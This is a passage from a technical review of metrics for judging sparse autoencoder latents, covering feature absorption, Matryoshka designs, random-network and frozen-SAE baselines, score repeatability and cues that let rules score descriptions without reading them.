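A score of 0 means that the main latents alone represent the concept, and 1 means that other latents have completely replaced them. The benchmark averages the score over tokens that the classifier labels correctly. The test is precise, but it covers only the spelling of single tokens, and absorption of other concepts could be more or less common.

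### Why a judge favours narrow latents

A latent that fires only on the word "short" is as easy to describe as the latents in a word-by-word dictionary. Wide SAEs that split and absorb general concepts contain more such latents, which should raise their average interpretability score.

The damaged "starts with S" latent, which does not activate on "short", can also score well, like the "mammal" latent that does not activate on pigs. If 5% of tokens start with S and occur independently, only about one 128-token text in 700 contains none, so a text with "short" in it will almost always contain another S-word that activates the latent. The judge's answer is then correct despite the gap. Fuzzing tests individual tokens, so it could reveal the gap, but only if "short" is one of the marked tokens.

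A dictionary of readable latents can still represent a general concept badly. This is a serious problem for someone who wants a "deception" latent to fire on every case of deception, though it matters little to someone browsing for interesting latents. It does not make the higher scores of wide SAEs false, even if part of the increase comes from rare latents getting an easier test.

### The effect of sparsity and training time

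The metrics also disagree about the best L0. The table combines the main trends in Karvonen and colleagues' results with those for width.

| Metric | When width grows | L0 that tends to work best |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Improves | Low |
| Loss recovered | Improves | High |
| Feature absorption | Worsens, only slightly for Matryoshka | High |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worsens for most designs, generally improves for Matryoshka | Mostly between 20 and 200 |
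| Targeted probe perturbation | Worsens in Gemma Scope | High, often above 400 |

SAEs also score better on RAVEL with an L0 above 400, which surprised Karvonen and colleagues because researchers usually work between 20 and 200. They suggest that each active latent in a very sparse SAE has to represent several concepts, which makes the concepts harder to change separately. They recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise across all the metrics.

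The results on first letters suggest why the automated score favours a low L0. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 tend to learn latents with high precision and low recall. When the latent for a letter fires, the token nearly always starts with that letter, but the latent misses many such tokens. At a high L0, latents have high recall but low precision, so they fire on many tokens that do not fit. SAEBench's test is better at detecting low precision than low recall, because its activating texts can include these misfirings, but it includes missed tokens only by chance.

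Chanin and colleagues' measure, which combines precision and recall, peaks at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones. They warn against treating these figures as optimal, because the results vary by letter. Still, the peak is a reason not to keep lowering L0 to improve readability.

Training time may have a similar effect. In their December 2024 post, Karvonen and colleagues reported that absorption and the automated score both increase during training, though dead latents distorted some of the absorption results in that release.

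Choosing the SAE with the highest automated score would therefore tend to select a wide SAE with a low L0. For every design except Matryoshka, these are also the settings with the most absorption. Results on spurious correlation removal also count against wide SAEs, but they are weaker evidence because Chanin's 2026 audit found both that metric and targeted probe perturbation unreliable. The researchers in these studies fixed a grid of widths and L0 values in advance rather than choosing them by score. A search aimed at the score might find other settings or exploit other weaknesses.

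### Matryoshka SAEs as a test of the score

Matryoshka SAEs make it possible to see what the score does when absorption falls sharply while width and L0 stay the same. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arranged a dictionary of 65,536 latents so that its first 2,048 form a small SAE, its first 6,144 a larger one, and so on through five sizes. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

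$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of five sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and the last term is a standard addition from earlier TopK SAEs. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is in the last group. If the "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short", the four smaller SAEs would reconstruct that token without either latent. Absorption would therefore raise four of the five error terms, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

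Bussmann and colleagues compared the Matryoshka SAE with SAEBench's other designs on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for ordinary BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. However, its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train.

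The tenfold difference in absorption came with no clear difference in the automated interpretability score. Bussmann and colleagues describe Matryoshka latents as comparable in interpretability to BatchTopK latents and better than those of many other designs. They plot the scores but do not state the size of the gain in the text. A researcher who compared the two designs on this score alone would have no reason to reject the better design, but also no reason to accept its extra training time. This is a weaker failure than a Goodhart effect, in which pursuing the score would make the SAE worse.

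The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better overall also has limits. Their advantage is largest at 65,000 latents and may vanish at smaller widths. On Pythia-160M they showed no advantage in spurious correlation removal, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's weaker representation of the concepts. Bussmann and colleagues also tested Matryoshka SAEs on a chess-playing model, where researchers know which board features a good dictionary should contain. The SAEs did about as well as other designs up to an L0 of 150 and somewhat worse above it. Bussmann and colleagues note that this model's activations have only 512 entries, so a high L0 is less sparse there than in Gemma.

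One of their smaller experiments comes closer to showing what selecting SAEs by score would do. They varied the number of nested dictionaries, training each version with 65,000 latents on 200 million tokens. Compared with five dictionaries, ten improved absorption slightly but significantly worsened the automated interpretability score and loss recovered. Three improved loss recovered but worsened absorption and spurious correlation removal. They kept five as a reasonable balance between the metrics.

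The automated score was thus one of the reasons for choosing a design with slightly more absorption. That choice looks sensible, since using ten dictionaries reduced absorption only slightly and also worsened loss recovered. The drop in the automated score is harder to interpret. The smallest dictionary in the ten-part version had only 384 latents instead of 2,048, and it had to reconstruct every activation on its own. Its latents may have been too general to describe easily, or the whole SAE may have been worse. Scores for each group of latents would help distinguish these explanations. If the first is right, the drop should be concentrated in the earliest groups.

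*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nesting in Matryoshka SAEs does not guarantee that different training runs, or SAEs with different sparsity, will reuse the same valuable latents. The automated score cannot measure this reuse because it evaluates one SAE at a time. Two runs could get equally high scores with largely different dictionaries, and a researcher who had studied a latent in one might find nothing like it in the other.

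## Whether the score separates trained SAEs from random ones

The architecture comparisons covered only properly trained SAEs on trained language models, so they don't show how much of the score depends on that training. A negative control tests this by removing what a measure is supposed to detect. If the automated interpretability score measures what an SAE has learned about a language model, it should fall sharply when the model has learned nothing or the SAE cannot learn. If the score stays high, most of it must come from something the control left in place.

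Two teams have run random controls and drawn different conclusions. One trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. The other kept the trained language model and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. Neither control tests the judge, since that would require something like swapping descriptions between latents.

### SAEs trained on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol, uses Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size the team compared five versions of the model:

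- Trained: the ordinary model.
- Re-randomised: Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- Re-randomised except embeddings: the same, but the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input and output.
- Step 0: the published weights from before any training.
- Noise control: the trained model, but with fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word enters as a different vector each time.

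They trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 on 100 million tokens, with dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activation. For each SAE they sampled 100 latents, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the descriptions and judged them. They reported the main test, fuzzing, as AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing or always giving the same answer scores 0.5.

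The trained and randomised models had similar scores. Only the noise control scored as low as a negative control should, well below both. Detection scores showed the same pattern. Heap and colleagues present the results as plotted curves, so "similar" is somewhat imprecise, and in the abstract they claim similarity only "in many settings". The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smaller models. In the largest, the trained model's scores appeared to drop in the later layers, where researchers expect the most abstract latents.

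The pattern held when the team repeated parts of the experiment with a billion training tokens, with other widths and sparsity levels, and with five random seeds on the smallest model.

In two further checks by Heap and colleagues on the 1-billion-parameter model, the score missed a severe loss of capacity but detected SAEs that had barely trained. For the first check, they made the dictionary only twice as wide as the activation and allowed four active latents. These SAEs were clearly worse on loss recovered and explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, but their automated scores stayed close to those of the standard SAEs. The very low L0 may have helped, since sparser SAEs tend to score higher. For the second check, they trained SAEs on only 1 million tokens. Scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and fell steeply in later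 ones.

### Why random networks have describable latents

The text that goes into a random network still has structure. The word "small" enters as the same vector every time. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, this vector is nearly perpendicular to those of most other words, and random layers transform it without erasing it. An SAE can then reconstruct many activations well by giving common words their own latents, much like the word-by-word dictionary described earlier. In the re-randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues show a latent whose top examples all contain "small" and another whose top examples all contain "tasks". The noise control has no such latents because its words have no fixed vectors.

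The same point can be put algebraically. Suppose the activation $x$ is a mixture of many possible signals $z$, of which only a few are present at once, plus a little noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $D$ are the signals' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Because $z$ is unchanged, the output is still a mixture of a few signals at a time, though along different directions, and an SAE can be used to look for them.

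The algebra does not cover the nonlinear steps in real networks, so Heap and colleagues simulated data from 512 signals in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a random two-layer network. On the raw data, SAEs needed far less activity to reach a given reconstruction quality than on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. After both passed through the network, the difference nearly disappeared, which suggests that the network makes even structureless input look sparse. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues do not settle whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparsity of text or mainly add to it.

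Random weights may also compute something useful. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings of a random transformer, so it could learn only input-output mappings that its random layers already implemented. Heap and colleagues describe its capabilities as surprising. But they did not train embeddings to suit the random layers in their own experiment, so simple word latents remain the more likely explanation for the high scores.

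### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and restricted the SAE. They built three baselines:

- Frozen Decoder: every latent keeps a random direction, while the encoder trains normally.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: every latent starts with a random direction, which can move as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The encoder trains normally.
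- Frozen Encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, so chance decides which contexts excite each latent. Training adjusts only the firing threshold and the decoder.

The baselines and the ordinary SAEs used the same data and settings, at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing refers to the RAVEL test from SAEBench.

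| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for the baseline, 0.90 for the trained SAE), sparse probing (0.69, 0.72) and causal editing (0.73, 0.72). Each comparison uses the baseline that scored best on that metric. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder, which does much worse on editing, and the editing score comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which does worse on probing.

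To compute the automated score, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents per SAE and gave the judge 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts for each. A judge that always gives the same answer therefore scores 0.5, compared with 0.71 on SAEBench. The Soft-Frozen Decoder averaged 0.87 according to the abstract and 0.88 according to the text, so its lead over a constant answer was at least 92% as large as the trained SAE's. These results come from a single run. If the scores of individual latents had a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the two SAEs' averages would have a standard error of 0.01, so the small gap between them could well be real.

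Both decoder baselines are weak controls for this score because it depends only on when latents fire, which their encoders could still learn. The Frozen Encoder is a better control. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so even if those latents had perfect scores, its average would be at most about 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. The automated score therefore separates a trained SAE from one with random firing patterns, at least in this experiment.

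Some of the Frozen Encoder's latents were still interpretable. This may be because the underlying language model was trained. If its activations for related texts lie close together, a random direction with a high threshold will sometimes pick out one such group.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still gain a component of

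$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

along any perpendicular direction. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong alignment. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any starting direction lying close enough to a given concept for a latent to reach it is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match with the concept, but a latent can still learn to point partly towards it.

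They also tried stricter limits. At a cosine of 0.95, the possible new component shrinks to 0.31, and explained variance falls from 0.79 to 0.69. One-latent probing falls only from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their view that the practical metrics depend only weakly on what the decoder learns, although they did not recompute the automated interpretability score under the stricter limits.

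### How close the baselines come on the practical tests

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the baselines do well at probing because the dictionary is large. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a given concept by chance. This is plausible for one-latent probing, which uses only the best latent for each concept. They explain the automated score the same way, but this is less plausible because the score is averaged over a random sample of latents, and a few chance matches hardly change the average.

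RAVEL's causal editing score averages two rates: how often an edit changes the intended fact, and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit with no effect scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it gets about 0.5. The fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and about 0.53 on Llama-3-8B, so a baseline can come within 0.04 of them without changing any of the intended facts. One Frozen Decoder run on Llama failed outright, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, yet it still got 0.485 for editing. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is the only setting where the trained SAEs score far enough above 0.5 for a meaningful comparison, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder roughly matches them there.

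Across all sites, two designs and five baseline variants, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It was better on explained variance in all 30. With three runs per SAE, a nonsignificant gap is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal. The results fit a modest benefit from training better than no benefit.

### What the controls rule out

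A high average score cannot by itself show that an SAE has found computation that the language model learned, because SAEs get similar scores on random networks, which have learned nothing.

The descriptions can still be accurate. If a latent fires on "small" and the explainer writes that it fires on words about size, the description is correct. But some descriptions were poor. In one fully re-randomised model, a latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the explainer described it as firing on nouns for entities with authority over something. This latent is easy to describe correctly, so the error is the explainer's, and the same description would also be wrong for a latent like this in a trained network.

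It also doesn't follow that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Any language model has to represent which word it is reading, so a word latent is a true but uninteresting finding about a trained model. Two SAEs can have the same average score even if one has found only word latents and the other has also found abstract ones. Heap and colleagues state that they do not claim SAEs capture nothing extra from trained transformers. The first version of their paper, from January 2025, went further and suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute.

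Korznikov and colleagues narrowed their conclusion in a similar way. The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ended with the claim that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML 2026 version concludes only that current metrics are insufficient to certify meaningful latents. The frozen baselines support only this narrower claim.

Their argument against SAEs themselves relies more on a separate experiment with artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. But unlike features in language, these features occurred independently, and the automated score cannot be computed on artificial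 data.

A defender of SAEs could also object that the controls test single latents, when the concepts may be carried only by groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer single latents, so this defence would give up the main uses of SAEs. They add that the best baseline trails the trained SAE by only 3 to 8% when a probe can use five latents. That understates the gap a little, because the error rate in the table rises from 15% for the trained SAE to 20% for the best baseline, which is a third more mistakes.

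### Measuring abstractness and reporting a baseline

Heap and colleagues also tried to measure what the score misses. For each latent they took the texts with its strongest activations and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$ of the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where the choice of base 2 gives the result in bits. A latent that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of 3.

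This measure does separate trained models from randomised ones. In trained models, average entropy rises from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models, it is generally lower and does not rise in this way. Individual latents in the 6.9-billion-parameter model also differ. Latents with higher entropy tend to have lower automated scores, but this tendency is weaker in the trained model than in the random networks. Only the trained model has latents that fire on many different words and still match their descriptions.

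The tendency in the trained model supports the earlier worry that selecting for the score favours single-word latents. But the evidence is a correlation among latents, and Heap and colleagues did not test the effect of selecting SAEs by score.

Entropy would be a bad target on its own. The noise control has consistently high entropy because its latents fire on words more or less at random. A latent for words starting with S would also have high entropy, although it represents only spelling. A latent that fires on "bank" only when the word means a financial institution would have an entropy of 0, even though it depends on context. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and note that it does not measure abstractness directly. Entropy is most informative alongside the automated score, since a latent with high entropy and a high score is hard to get from a random network.

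Both teams also want researchers to report random baselines routinely. Korznikov and colleagues propose training all three frozen SAEs alongside any new design, with the same data and settings, and comparing its score with theirs on each metric separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre graphics card, so training all four would take about 48 hours. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether repeated training runs find the same directions, and it also reports every score against that of a random dictionary.

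A baseline changes the ranking of SAEs only if it is measured separately for each design, because subtracting the same value from every score preserves their order. Suppose a wide SAE scores 0.90 and its frozen counterpart 0.88, while a narrow SAE scores 0.85 and its counterpart 0.78. The wide SAE has the higher raw score, but the narrow one gained more from training, 0.07 compared with 0.02. A matched baseline would therefore remove much of the advantage that a wide SAE gets just from having rarer latents.

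## Whether the score is repeatable and free of shortcuts

Comparing a trained SAE's score with a random baseline shows how much training adds, but the comparison means little if either score would change on another run. SAEBench picks latents and texts at random and uses a language model to write and judge the descriptions, so repeated runs rarely give exactly the same score. Chanin measured this variation by scoring four public SAEs five times each with different random seeds. A second set of runs used the same 1,000 latents each time, so the remaining variation comes mainly from the language model.

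| SAE | New latents each run: mean (standard deviation) | Same latents each run: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.839 (0.004) | 0.846 (0.002) |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.820 (0.003) | 0.829 (0.003) |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.868 (0.003) | 0.867 (0.002) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.860 (0.004) | 0.858 (0.003) |

These differences are small. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin uses a wider 95% margin than usual. For the first SAE, the smallest reliable difference is

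$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93 \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$$

Two SAEs with the same true score would differ in measured score by more than this margin in about one comparison out of 20. The margin is uncertain, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The two Gemma SAEs, one four times as wide as the other, have scores 0.019 apart, which is just large enough to count as a difference.

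A repeatable score can also miss the same fault every time, and the automated score does not depend on the decoder. In a separate test, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the narrower Gemma SAE. The automated score stayed at 0.790, while RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. However, an SAE with random weights and the same L0 got a lower automated score of 0.694, slightly below the floor of 0.714.

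The intact SAE scored 0.790 in this test and 0.820 in the table, a gap almost twice the smallest reliable difference. Chanin attributes such differences to a reduced setup, which sampled 200 latents instead of 1,000. But a smaller sample should make the average noisier without lowering it, so something else may have differed too.

### Why a repeatable score can fail to rank similar SAEs

Repeated runs measure the noise around one finished SAE. To choose between designs, a researcher also needs their scores to differ by more than the differences between training seeds. Chanin tested this with four Matryoshka variants that differed only in the number of nested dictionary sizes randomly sampled at each training step, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and scored every run at nine points after a warm-up period.

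For each metric, Chanin split the variance of the scores into three parts: differences between variants, between training seeds of the same variant, and between points in the same run. The first part's share is

$$\frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in 1,000 trials and 0.10 in about one in 50. Chanin therefore counts a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric separates the variants, and a share between 0.10 and 0.20 as weak evidence. Only seven of 34 metrics passed 0.20. The automated interpretability score fell in the weak range, with a share of 0.16 for the variant, compared with 0.11 for the training seed and 0.72 for the point in training. The best variant was also not the same for all three seeds.

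This can happen even to a repeatable score. Suppose the true scores of several designs have a standard deviation of 0.002, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.004. The noise is only about half a percent of a typical score. But it has four times the variance of the true scores, so differences between designs account for only 20% of the variance in the results, even before counting random variation between training runs.

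The result does not prove that the score cannot detect differences in quality. The four variants may be equally interpretable, in which case a good metric should not separate them. The share for the point in training also includes real improvement over time, which makes the variant's share look smaller. The language model's loss when using the SAE's reconstruction had the same variant share, 0.16, and most people would still consider that loss a meaningful measure. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different seeds was 0.67 for the automated score, higher than for most of the other metrics. The score seems to contain some signal, but too little to identify the best variant from one training run.

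Chanin also compared designs that differ more, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each at L0s of 50 and 100. The spread in score across these four SAEs was 1.8 times the score's jitter from one point in training to the next. For squared reconstruction error, the ratio was 14.2. Chanin calls picking a winner at ratios of 2 or less "roughly a coin flip", which seems too pessimistic. If both the spread and the jitter follow normal distributions, the score would rank a random pair correctly about 84% of the time at a ratio of 1.8. But Chanin trained each SAE only once, so part of the spread may come from chance differences between training runs.

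### What a synthetic test can and cannot check

Chanin could check sparse probing and two of the disentanglement metrics against the synthetic model, whose features are known. The model switches on a few features at a time, gives each a random strength and adds up their directions. An SAE trained on these sums can then be graded on how well it recovers the features.

The automated score needs text, and a sample from this model is only a vector of numbers. Someone could write texts for each feature, but the score would depend heavily on how they wrote them. Chanin still lists the automated interpretability score among the metrics to report by default, because it is repeatable and rises during training. That recommendation isn't based on any test of whether a higher score means a better SAE.

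The synthetic test did expose problems in the two disentanglement metrics, which both work by deleting latents:

- Targeted probe perturbation: with the usual ten latents deleted, the scores of 35 trained SAEs had a Spearman correlation of -0.03 with how well the SAEs had recovered the features. On Gemma-2-2B, with 50 or more latents deleted, the score fell as training went on for all four SAEs.
- Spurious correlation removal: with ten latents deleted, the correlation was a respectable 0.65, but a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 deleted, the correlation was -0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

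Chanin advises against both metrics largely because of these results. The case against targeted probe perturbation is stronger, since it fails at its standard setting and is also very noisy there, with a standard deviation across repeated runs of 39% of its average. The case against spurious correlation removal is weaker when ten latents are deleted. In three other versions of the synthetic model, its correlation ranged from 0.90 to -0.10, but each version had only five trained SAEs.

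This weakens part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, which scored better on these two metrics in SAEBench. It doesn't affect the finding that they have lower absorption, because Chanin did not audit that metric.

### Pipeline settings and the scores of individual latents

Chanin's repeated runs kept the text source, the explainer and the judge the same. Researchers who publish scores often choose these differently. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much such choices matter on SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They scored the same latents several times, changing one of four things:

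- the collection of texts (the Pile, which matches the SAEs' training data, the web collection C4, Wikipedia, or code from GitHub)
- the random draw of activating texts from one collection
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description

Their measure of reliability, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between latents:

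$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value near 1 means a latent keeps its score when the setting changes, and values below 0.5 count as poor. A value near 0 means the score from one setting barely helps predict the score from another.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
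|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Draw of activating texts | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection, the test closest to SAEBench's, gives fairly stable scores when the explainer changes or the description is reworded, but not when the texts change. Some of the difference between text collections may be legitimate, because a latent for programming syntax should look different on Wikipedia, but that doesn't explain why scores change when new texts are drawn from the same collection.

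van der Ben and colleagues then compared the variance from these settings with the variance from SAE architecture. The settings together accounted for more on every metric and both models. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and architecture for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus, the collection of texts accounted for 50% and architecture for 11%, its highest share anywhere in the study.

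They conclude that researchers who use one collection and one draw cannot reliably attribute a difference in scores to architecture. This conclusion is too strong for average scores, because the percentages describe the scores of individual latents, and much of the noise in individual scores cancels out in an average. Chanin's average over 1,000 latents has a standard deviation of only 0.004, which implies a spread of about $0.004 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.13$ among the individual latents' scores, or nearly two of SAEBench's 14 texts.

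A clear difference between designs can also account for only a small share of the variance. On simulation, standard SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs for Pythia differed by 0.44 standard deviations, the largest gap that van der Ben and colleagues found on that model. Between two equally large groups, a gap of this size accounts for only about 5% of the variance. Yet even with 100 latents per SAE, the smallest sample they report, it would be about three standard errors. Users of the score should worry more that the gap did not carry over to other metrics. On fuzzing, the same two designs differed by only 0.01 standard deviations.

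Changes in the average matter more for comparisons between papers. Across the four collections of texts, the average detection score on Pythia ranged from 0.655 to 0.688, and the average simulation score from 0.567 to 0.705. A new SAE could appear to beat an old one just because its designers used different texts. SAEBench largely avoids this problem by running every SAE through the same pipeline.

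The problem is much bigger for anyone who uses the score to pick individual latents. On detection, the ten best latents from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with new draws and reporting both the intraclass correlation and this overlap. They used one judge and one layer per model throughout, and do not claim their percentages apply elsewhere.

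### Rules that ignore the description

A score may also be repeatable because the test reveals the answer the same way each time. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such shortcuts with simple rules that never use the description. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored by Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen latents of a GPT-2 SAE.

In these runs the judge sees short texts with some tokens marked. Neuronpedia cuts most activating texts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation is on the centre token in 91.3% of them, and that token is usually marked. In texts that do not activate the latent, the software marks randomly chosen tokens, but it resets its random-number generator each time, so the marks fall in the same places, which almost never include the centre.

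A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same texts using the descriptions. Counting the marks works nearly as well as the centre-token rule, at 0.969, because non-activating texts have 3.6 marks on average and activating texts have 1.9.

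Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in non-activating texts were instead placed at random, the centre rule would score only 0.880 and would beat the judges in about half of the runs (523 of 1,001). The result for the counting rule is safer because it does not depend on where the marks fall.

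These cues do not apply to SAEBench because its test shows the judge unmarked text. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the description. For SAEBench, this would mean reporting at least the floor of 0.714 beside an SAE's 0.839.

Chen's inspection of SAEBench's code also affects the earlier calculation about rare latents. The software runs the language model on 128-token sequences but gives the judge texts of only 21 tokens. A shorter text is less likely to activate a latent by chance. If the random texts are also 21 tokens long, the judge that misses every weak activation would score 0.93 on the narrow SAE and 0.98 on the wide one, instead of 0.67 and 0.90. The wide SAE's advantage would then shrink from 0.23 to 0.05, which is still about three times the smallest reliable difference.

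Judges do not necessarily use a cue that is present in the data. Each of three language models judged 16 texts from the first 50 latents in which the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer. Each model accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating texts without a centre mark and rejected all five non-activating texts with one. This suggests they were not following the cue, though 16 texts per model is very little evidence. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on latents where the counting rule also did well (a Spearman correlation of about 0.3), so they may still have used the number of marks.

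Chen also tested whether the position cue changes which latents score best, using simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 49 latents on Neuronpedia's centred texts and again on natural texts where the peak could be anywhere. The average correlation with the true activations fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the two rankings of latents had a Spearman correlation of 0.732. **The test did not show that the cue reorders latents**, although with one judge, one SAE and 49 latents it could have missed a partial reordering. On the natural texts, replacing each description with one for a different latent cut Jev's score to 0.013, so its score there depended on the description.

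The risk is greater if someone trains the judge on such data. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's centred texts, with and without the descriptions. It scored 0.526 with them and 0.438, or 83% as much, without them. On natural texts, the version trained with descriptions fell to 0.193. A team that tuned its judge on centred texts could therefore report much better scores even if the judge had learned little about using descriptions.

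### Scoring latents without descriptions

Even without such cues, a low score is not enough to tell whether the description or the latent is at fault. Paulo and Belrose therefore leave out the description in their method, presented in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

In their main test, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five short texts and has to pick the odd one out. Four of the texts activate the latent with similar strength, and the fifth does not activate it at all. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. A person or model that can see what the four texts have in common will do better, even if the pattern is hard to put into words.

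Paulo and Belrose did the intruder detection task themselves for 56 latents from SAEs on the small language model SmolLM2-135M, and were right 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's intruder detection scores for the same latents had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. The comparison favours intruder detection, since Claude and the humans did the same task, but it still suggests that detection scores predict only rather weakly whether people can recognise a latent's pattern.

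The fuzzing result is hard to reconcile with the very low reliability van der Ben and colleagues report, because a score that is mostly noise could not correlate this well with anything. Paulo and Belrose used 100 prompts per latent for each automated method, which averages out much of the noise and may explain part of the difference.

Using both kinds of test can help show whether the latent or its description is at fault. If a judge finds the intruder easily but the latent's detection score is low, the latent has a recognisable pattern and the description probably misses it. If both scores are low, the latent is probably hard to interpret. A high detection score with poor intruder detection could mean that the latent is clear only at its strongest activations, which make up much of SAEBench's test but only a tenth of Paulo and Belrose's.

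Another of their experiments suggests that this last case is common. They gave Llama 3.1 70B five texts that activated the same latent, four from the strongest tenth of its activations and one from the weakest. Llama picked out the weak one 51% of the time, so the weak activations of many latents must look different from the strong ones.

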